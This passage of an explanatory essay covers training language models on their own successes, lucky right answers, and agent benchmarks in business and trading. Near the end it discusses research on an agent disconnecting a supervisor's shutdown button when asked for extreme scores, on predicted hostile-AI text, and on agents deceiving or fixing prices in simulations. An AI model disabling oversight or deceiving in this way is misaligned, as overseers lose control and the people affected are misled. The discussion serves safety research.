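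Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already proved that a closely related loop converges, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Their version keeps all the attempts and weights each by its return. They also assume that the program stores exact probabilities instead of estimating them with a network.

Convergence can fail if the loop grades attempts against goals they weren't pursuing. Some programs label an attempt with whatever goal it happened to reach, then learn from it as an example of how to reach that goal. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give an example with two goals and two actions, where the right action for a goal reaches it 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. After one round, the policy picks the right action only 60% of the time and reaches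 its goal in

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52%

of attempts. More rounds don't help, and a program that starts with the best policy gets worse. The recipe collection in an earlier section had the same fault.

### Retraining on padlocks and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining on two games. In the padlock game described earlier, retraining cut the model's false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. A model certain of success would score 1.39 if its true chance of succeeding were 25%, and 0.18 if it were 84%.

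A smaller version with six switches shows where the false confidence came from. Flipping the last three switches one after another tries only four of their eight combinations. But a model trained on experts was almost certain that the lock would open after these flips, because experts flip all three only when the code requires it. Retraining gave the model examples in which the lock stayed shut.

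This remedy depends on fresh trials. The developers don't need to see the hidden part of the code, but chance has to set it again for each attempt, regardless of what the model does. The model can then learn the true probability:

P(result | model's action) = average over the hidden facts of P(result | action, hidden facts)

Each possible hidden fact is weighted by how common it is, rather than by how often it led an expert to take a given action. Developers can reset a padlock to do this but can't rerun last year's stock market.

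Douglas and colleagues had the model play 10,000 games of noughts and crosses, always moving first and conditioning on victory. They trained it on these games, repeated the process, and measured its average score with and without the victory label.

| | Moving first, no label | Moving first, victory label | Moving second, no label | Moving second, victory label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
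| After one round | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

When the model moved first, it scored about as well without the label after one round of retraining as it had previously scored with it, and the advantage of adding the label fell by more than half over the two rounds. The new games never covered moving second. In that position, the model's play without the label did not improve, and the label helped slightly more than before. The model was tiny and the game is simple, but this is the most direct evidence on whether a claim of success still helps after such training.

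### The link with policy gradients

Much of reinforcement learning uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters in the direction that most quickly raises its expected reward. Russo shows that the simplest of these, REINFORCE, is the same loop taken in very small steps. If a developer trains on a batch of successes for just one step before collecting new attempts, then

direction that best imitates the successes = direction that raises the success rate ÷ current success rate

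Dividing by the success rate changes the length of the step but not its direction. If a developer instead takes many steps on one batch, the model moves towards the success-conditioned version of the model that produced the batch. This can save money, since generating and grading attempts often costs far more than training further on old ones.

Because of this link, the argument about luck also applies to REINFORCE with yes-or-no rewards. Both methods learn from whatever the model tries, and neither forces it to explore. Russo warns that progress could stall if the model settles on a poor policy too early.

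### Too few attempts, or none

The convergence proof assumes unlimited attempts, and luck has more influence when there are few. If one strategy works 55% of the time and another 50%, and the model tries each 100 times, the worse strategy will have more wins about 22% of the time. With 1,000 tries each, that falls to about 1%. Training on many tasks helps if the same strategies apply to all of them, because the results can then be pooled.

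Bad luck can also remove a good strategy. If a model uses a strategy in 1% of its attempts and succeeds with it 60% of the time, about two in three batches of 64 attempts will contain no successful example of it. Training on the successes from one of those batches makes the strategy even rarer.

More attempts don't help if developers keep only extreme results. In the game of banking or gambling, if the loop keeps only scores of 10, the model always gambles after a single round of training, and more rounds don't correct this.

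A model can write the same program hundreds of times, but nobody can repeatedly found the same company to see how often it survives. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training for reasoning works best when developers can check the reward, which must be reliable enough that raising it improves performance on the real task. The grader of a business plan usually sees only the plan. If the grader is a person or a model whose ideas of good business come from success stories, the grades will reflect the same selective reporting. Further rounds of training would then make the plans more appealing to the grader without making them more likely to succeed.

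### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even when a question has a fixed answer, a faulty method can reach it by luck. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. A training loop that checks only final answers keeps the 16/64 solution and trains the model on the trick.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses that first fraction to illustrate one of six kinds of flawed success. In others, the model tests a few cases and declares a general rule, or makes an error that happens not to affect the answer. A "miracle step" is a jump from confused working to the correct result.

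Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues had a small model answer without writing out any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed success. The model could apparently reach many answers without the reasoning it wrote down.

Other researchers have measured how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check mathematics solutions by three open models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) combined the judgements of physicists and AI models on difficult physics problems. *SEABED* (2026) tests reasoning about audio recordings and counts a correct answer as a lucky guess if the recording doesn't support the stated reasoning.

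| Source | Models and questions | Share of correct answers with flawed or unsupported reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models, mathematics | 20% to 40% |
| Mang and colleagues | Four leading models of 2025, on questions that a smaller model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning | 14% (GPT-5) to 48% (o4-mini) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, physics | 16% |
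| *SEABED* | Three audio models | 9% to 26% |

These shares overstate the role of luck, because Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step in each solution whether or not the answer depended on it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) separates fatal errors from minor ones in one model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics contest. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.17 fatal errors, and those with wrong answers averaged 2.31.

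Automatic checking adds errors by being too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Ding and colleagues found that many models flagged trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of correct solutions. Three AI judges accepted the altered versions about as often as the originals, at least 92% of the time.

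### Whether training on answers improves the reasoning

A flawed method has to keep producing right answers to survive training, just as a gamble has to keep winning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one as

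(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose that half the attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every right answer a score of +0.82, whatever the reasoning behind it, and every wrong answer a score of −1.22. Sound reasoning averages +0.61 and unsound reasoning −0.61, because the failures of unsound reasoning outweigh its lucky successes.

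The theorem requires that groups of attempts be large and that sound reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition can fail when a model has a bias that happens to give the right answer. It probably fails when the model has memorised the answer, because bad reasoning then succeeds as often as good reasoning, and training on the answer favours neither.

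Experiments differ on how much the reasoning improves in practice. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, counting an answer only if an AI judge also approved the reasoning. On two mathematics contests, the trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly, and many solutions were still flawed after the model had learned to answer most of the easier training questions.

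Taşaltı and colleagues cast doubt on that measurement, since the judge Wen and colleagues used was one of the three that missed the altered numbers. They also found that requiring a judge's approval lowered older models' scores by an average of 19.7 points, but newer models' scores by only 4.1. The smaller drop could reflect better reasoning, but judges that mostly follow the final answer would also produce it once most answers were right.

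In their own test, Ding and colleagues found that the flawed share of a 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions stayed at about 30% as the model became more accurate.

A model can also learn to reach the answer without using its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. It reliably affected the answer more only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the puzzles where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

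Grading the reasoning as well as the answer produces clearer gains. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions against a checklist for each problem, then used its scores as the reward for training a second model. Miracle steps were 71% less common than with rewards for answers alone. In one contest, the share of problems that the second model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

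Ding and colleagues found that flawed successes are useful early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution. Their method therefore gives a sound success 1 point, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. Training encourages solutions that score above average, so it encourages flawed successes until sound successes outnumber failures, and then discourages them. The method improved results on two mathematics contests and a set of science questions.

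### Learning from recorded failures

A loop that discards failures loses information about what went wrong. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on correct answers alone did little to reduce the probability of plausible wrong ones. Adding negative examples helped the model identify wrong answers, and near misses had the most influence. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that a convincing but wrong solution is more useful than one with a formatting mistake, and proposes a way to generate convincing wrong solutions.

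A model can improve by training on its failures alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares training that only rewards right answers with training that only penalises wrong ones. Rewarding right answers improved the first attempt but made attempts less varied, which lowered the chance that at least one of many would be right. Penalising wrong answers improved results at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat methods that do both. Penalising only wrong answers also never directly reinforces a right answer reached by luck.

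A failed attempt may still contain good work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct, while 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong. The correct steps in failed attempts may be why training on them can help. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model trained on 19,000 solutions with wrong answers improved substantially, though it scored 5% to 10% below one trained on the same number of solutions with correct answers.

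An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can also learn from failures by keeping notes, without any change to its parameters. *ReasoningBank* (2025) tests three ways of writing such notes, with Gemini 2.5 Flash carrying out tasks on a shopping website.

| Method | Score with notes from successes only | Score with notes from successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
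| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Synapse and AWM were designed to store successful attempts. Adding failures helped one slightly and hurt the other. ReasoningBank, which draws general lessons from each attempt, including what to avoid, gained 3.2 points when failures were added. These results come from one model and one kind of task, but they suggest that keeping failures helps only if the agent can tell what to learn from them.

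The notes can still record lucky successes. According to *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the model judges for itself whether each attempt succeeded, without seeing the true grade, and writes its notes based on that judgement. A note about a success therefore has the same weaknesses as "this worked" in human writing. *ReasoningBank* reports that the method tolerated errors in these judgements.

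### When a claim of success still matters

Training on successes reduces how much claiming success in a prompt can help or harm. The next table continues the example of the steady strategy and the gamble, starting from text that mostly reports surprising results. It assumes that the words "it worked" are still as misleading as they were in that text, where they multiplied the gamble's odds by about 5.3.

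| Rounds of training | Gamble's share, result omitted | Gamble's share, success claimed | True success rate, result omitted | True success rate, success claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 59.9% | 59.6% |

The claim lowers performance by 19 percentage points before training, but by less than half a point after three rounds, because by then the model has almost stopped producing the gamble.

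If the words instead come to refer to the model's own graded attempts, claiming success has the same effect as one more round of training. After two rounds, the claim would raise the true success rate from 59.6% to 59.9%. A label that developers attach during training, like the one for victory in noughts and crosses, could take on this meaning, but an ordinary sentence such as "the plan worked" may not, because the training loop doesn't need to attach such a sentence to successful attempts.

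A claim of success should therefore help an assistant little on mathematics and programming tasks like those in its training. It should matter more on unfamiliar tasks, as it did when the noughts and crosses model moved second. Asking an assistant which business to start may be close to the first row of the table, because developers can't grade the model on hundreds of businesses it has run, and its advice still depends heavily on what people wrote about their own businesses.

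## Whether following luck limits what language-model agents can do

If conditioning on success selects whatever accompanied it, agents built from text predictors may have a ceiling that better prediction can't raise. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A model trained to predict text learns what accompanied success in written records.
2. Acting well requires knowing what causes success, which can differ from what accompanied it because of luck, hidden knowledge or selective reporting.
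3. For a familiar plan, the records at least show roughly how it tends to turn out. For a plan that no one has carried out, only knowledge of causes can help.

Such agents should therefore do poorly at new plans, however well they imitate old ones.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism. An agent about to reorganise a company's database needs a "forward model", which predicts the results of an action, including side effects, before the agent takes it. According to the paper, language-model agents mostly lack one, although some developers prompt the language model itself to simulate what would happen.

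Douglas and colleagues trace the failures with the informed trader and the three-diamond game to the structure of the data, so a larger model or more data of the same kind can't fix them. In a billion more random card games, a third of the winners would still have opened with a diamond, and data on another million trades would still leave out what the trader knew.

Their claim is narrower than the sceptic's, because they accept that a predictor can learn about causes. Data of a different kind, such as the trader's notes, would help. They also prove that retraining a model on its own attempts removes both faults in the long run, as the previous section described.

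### Learning about causes from text

Retraining works for tasks that developers can set up in advance. An agent facing a new task may have to find out for itself what causes what. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to do this purely by imitation.

In one study, an agent learned from recordings of an expert working with five quantities, A to E. Some quantities influenced others, in a pattern that changed from game to game. The expert first changed each quantity in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to raise a chosen quantity as high as possible. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the agent still scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the expert's than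 those of simple rules based on correlations.

The agent had learned from the recordings how to find causes, and it could apply that method to a cause it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, when the prompt included examples of experiments with explanations.

The agent had to experiment during the test, because watching the quantities change was not enough. Unlike in most business decisions, it could alter any quantity without penalty and see the result at once, and the expert had no hidden knowledge, because the recordings included the expert's experiments.

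Text also contains the conclusions of other people's experiments. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4 identified the direction of cause and effect well above chance, and attributes this to the many causal claims in scientific writing. Such claims can identify a cause when a list of results can't. If every good loaf in a baker's records had both new flour and a hotter oven, the records don't show which one mattered, but a note that the oven made the difference would resolve this. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations helped agents in this situation.

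Willig and colleagues, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, object that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". The experiment with five quantities is evidence that imitation is not always limited in this way. But explanations can have the same bias as the records, because the people who write explanations already know how each decision turned out.

A user can also ask how often each plan works instead of asking for a success story. Some models forecast economics experiments with little exaggeration, as an earlier section described. An agent that chose the action with the best average forecast would bank in the one-move game, because averaging removes the effect of luck. It would still fail with the informed trader's records, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of the trader's hidden knowledge. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a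 forum post on building agents that judge actions by what those actions are evidence for, likewise warns that such agents struggle with causality.

### Proofs and programs

A 2026 result in mathematics contradicts the sceptic's conclusion as a general claim. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology, with the main result proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model had no successful attempt to imitate, because none had been written down.

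Relying on luck does little harm in mathematics, because a proof found by a lucky guess is still a proof. OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it succeeded on about 9% of them. The failed attempts waste only computing time for a mathematician with a reliable checker, but if someone founded companies on a model's advice, the same failure rate would mean that about 91% of them went bankrupt.

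Even for a large program, there can be a way to check the result. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the model Claude. Nobody had done this rewrite before, but the new program could be checked against the behavior of the old one.

These results support the reply about feedback more than the idea that a model trained only to predict text can act well. Developers now also train models on graded attempts at mathematics and programming, and agents can run a program, read the error and try again.

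### Running a company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested agents where feedback is slow and noisy. Each agent ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agent set prices, bought advertising and funded research, but it couldn't see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay. Spending often took weeks to bring in revenue, and competitors and the economy kept changing.

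Sixteen models had three attempts each, and only three models ever finished with more money than they started with.

| | Final cash in best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by its best run. Its other two companies failed around day 190, so ranking models by their best runs also introduces survivorship bias.

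The fixed rules beat every agent without using a language model. But Chen and colleagues had tested many versions of the rules in the simulation and reported the best. The rules benefited from repeated attempts at the same problem, while each agent had to learn within a single run. The comparison is therefore better evidence that feedback helps than that there is a limit on what language models can do.

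The agents learned something about causes. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more of their advertising money on the most effective channel than they would have by guessing at random, and they forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did. Since the company and its customers were invented, they couldn't have copied these facts from a success story. This learning would not have been visible from final results alone, a general weakness of such tests that *AutoVend* (2026) also points out.

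### Picking shares and strategies

Investment gives even less reliable feedback. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-sized models through three periods of the American stock market, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single good return is weak evidence of skill.

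Wang then split each return into the part explained by the market and common investment styles, and the remainder, called alpha, which could reflect skill at choosing shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The agents bought shares with favourable news, but in tests with two models they earned as much without the headlines.

The test period also matters. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how shares had moved during 2022, its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the real movements. For the period after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25. The list of shares also had a survivorship bias, because Wang chose companies that are large today. Investing equally in all of them would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

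These results fit the sceptic's prediction, but they would also be expected if almost nobody can beat the market. Professional fund managers rarely show lasting skill either, and they don't choose shares by predicting text. The agents were much better at following instructions than at beating the market. One rule about holding cash in uncertain markets cut the share of a model's portfolio held in stocks by about 30 percentage points.

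Business advice shows a different problem. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven models choices such as whether a company should make a distinctive product or compete on low costs. The models mostly favoured the distinctive product, long-term plans and using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 with different prompts, including some that promised a reward for success. For two of the seven choices, no prompt reduced the preferred answer by as much as 2%. For the other five, much of the change came from reversing the order of the options.

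Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' advice to fashionable business writing in the training text, but they didn't test that explanation or measure which advice would have worked. If they are right, the models recommend a strategy because people often write about it, not because it often wins by luck. The models' tendency to recommend long-term plans is also evidence against the idea that they favour quick, spectacular wins. The researchers suggest asking for examples of companies that succeeded and failed with each option before asking for advice.

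### Asking for more than anyone has achieved

An agent that stays close to recorded behavior may also be safer. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* describes a video game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the game and sets the player's score to zero. The player can disconnect the button, and the best policy is to do so immediately. But if only one in 1,000 recorded players did this, conditioning on a good score would raise that share from 0.100% to about 0.101%. A Decision Transformer would therefore almost never disconnect the button, even though it might play well.

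*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* extends this argument to other unwanted behaviour. Agents that imitate people are unlikely to perform much better than the best people, but they are also less likely to invent new ways to cheat, deceive or avoid being switched off. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately use predictors' faults to keep a powerful model from acting effectively in dangerous areas.

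A commenter on the post about the shutdown button replied that this protection could fail if someone asks for a score higher than any on record. Suppose the supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing the button each minute, and higher scores take longer to earn. If disconnecting the button is still a one-in-1,000 choice and all players are equally skilled, Bayes' rule gives these results.

| Minutes needed for the requested score | Chance of lasting that long with the button connected | Share of those who last that long who disconnected it |
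|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 96% |

An agent asked for a modest score leaves the button alone, but one asked for an extreme score will almost certainly disconnect it. Above a certain score, a rare action that reliably produces it is a more likely explanation than luck. Raymond D, who wrote the post, replied that a real model might not make this inference, because it would have no examples of such scores and would have to generalise from lower ones.

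*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to text. It treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produced its training text, and a prompt as an observation that the model's predictions must account for. For example, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was an exceptional human player in 1990, but a computer by 2022.

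Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about requests such as "a full solution to the AI alignment problem", the problem of making powerful AI do what people intend. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to people writing such a document this year, and a one-in-10,000 probability to a hostile AI existing and writing a convincing fake. If it were then conditioned on such a document existing, the model would predict the hostile AI's text 99% of the time. That text could be dangerous even if no such AI existed. More generally, strange requests may lead a model to predict "strange out-of-distribution worlds".

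Less dramatic explanations for the same document may be more likely, such as a joke or an empty boast. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the title, it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. GPT-3.5 had been through post-training, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about pure predictors.

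Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for no more than the model can deliver. A developer could write a series of increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit. They also considered accepting only machine-checked proofs, but thought this would rarely help because people can't formally verify most of what they want from AI. The mathematical results of 2026 make that option more useful than it looked in 2023, but it still doesn't work for tasks such as writing a business plan.

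Agents can misbehave when people demand results, as GPT-5 did on the impossible programming puzzles. *CoffeeBench* (2026) cites reports of agents deceiving under pressure to reach goals, and of agents fixing prices and misleading suppliers in business simulations. However, training agents to earn rewards could produce all of this even if they inferred nothing about how successful people behaved.

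### What would settle the disagreement

The sceptic's argument is strongest for tasks with hidden facts and only one attempt, where neither experiments nor retraining can fill the gaps in the record. The main argument that agents can still be capable is that they can learn how to investigate causes, and that many valuable tasks let them check their work and try again.

The argument about danger depends on a related ability, working out how to reach an unprecedented score. A model that can't do this will neither achieve such a score nor find the harmful shortcut. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* states this trade-off for one kind of conditioning, which makes a model more dangerous to the extent that it makes the model more powerful.

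Researchers could test this by training a Decision Transformer on the shutdown game and requesting ever higher scores. If the share of games with a disconnected button rose as in the table, the model would be combining causes in ways that never appeared in its training records. If it kept playing like an ordinary good player, it would be more limited but safer.

A business test could let agents rehearse in *CEO-Bench* as many times as Chen and colleagues adjusted the fixed rules, then change how the simulated customers behave. If the agents' improvement disappeared after the change, that would suggest they had memorised what worked. If it lasted, they had probably learned how to find out what works, and the sceptic would have to explain why real companies are different.
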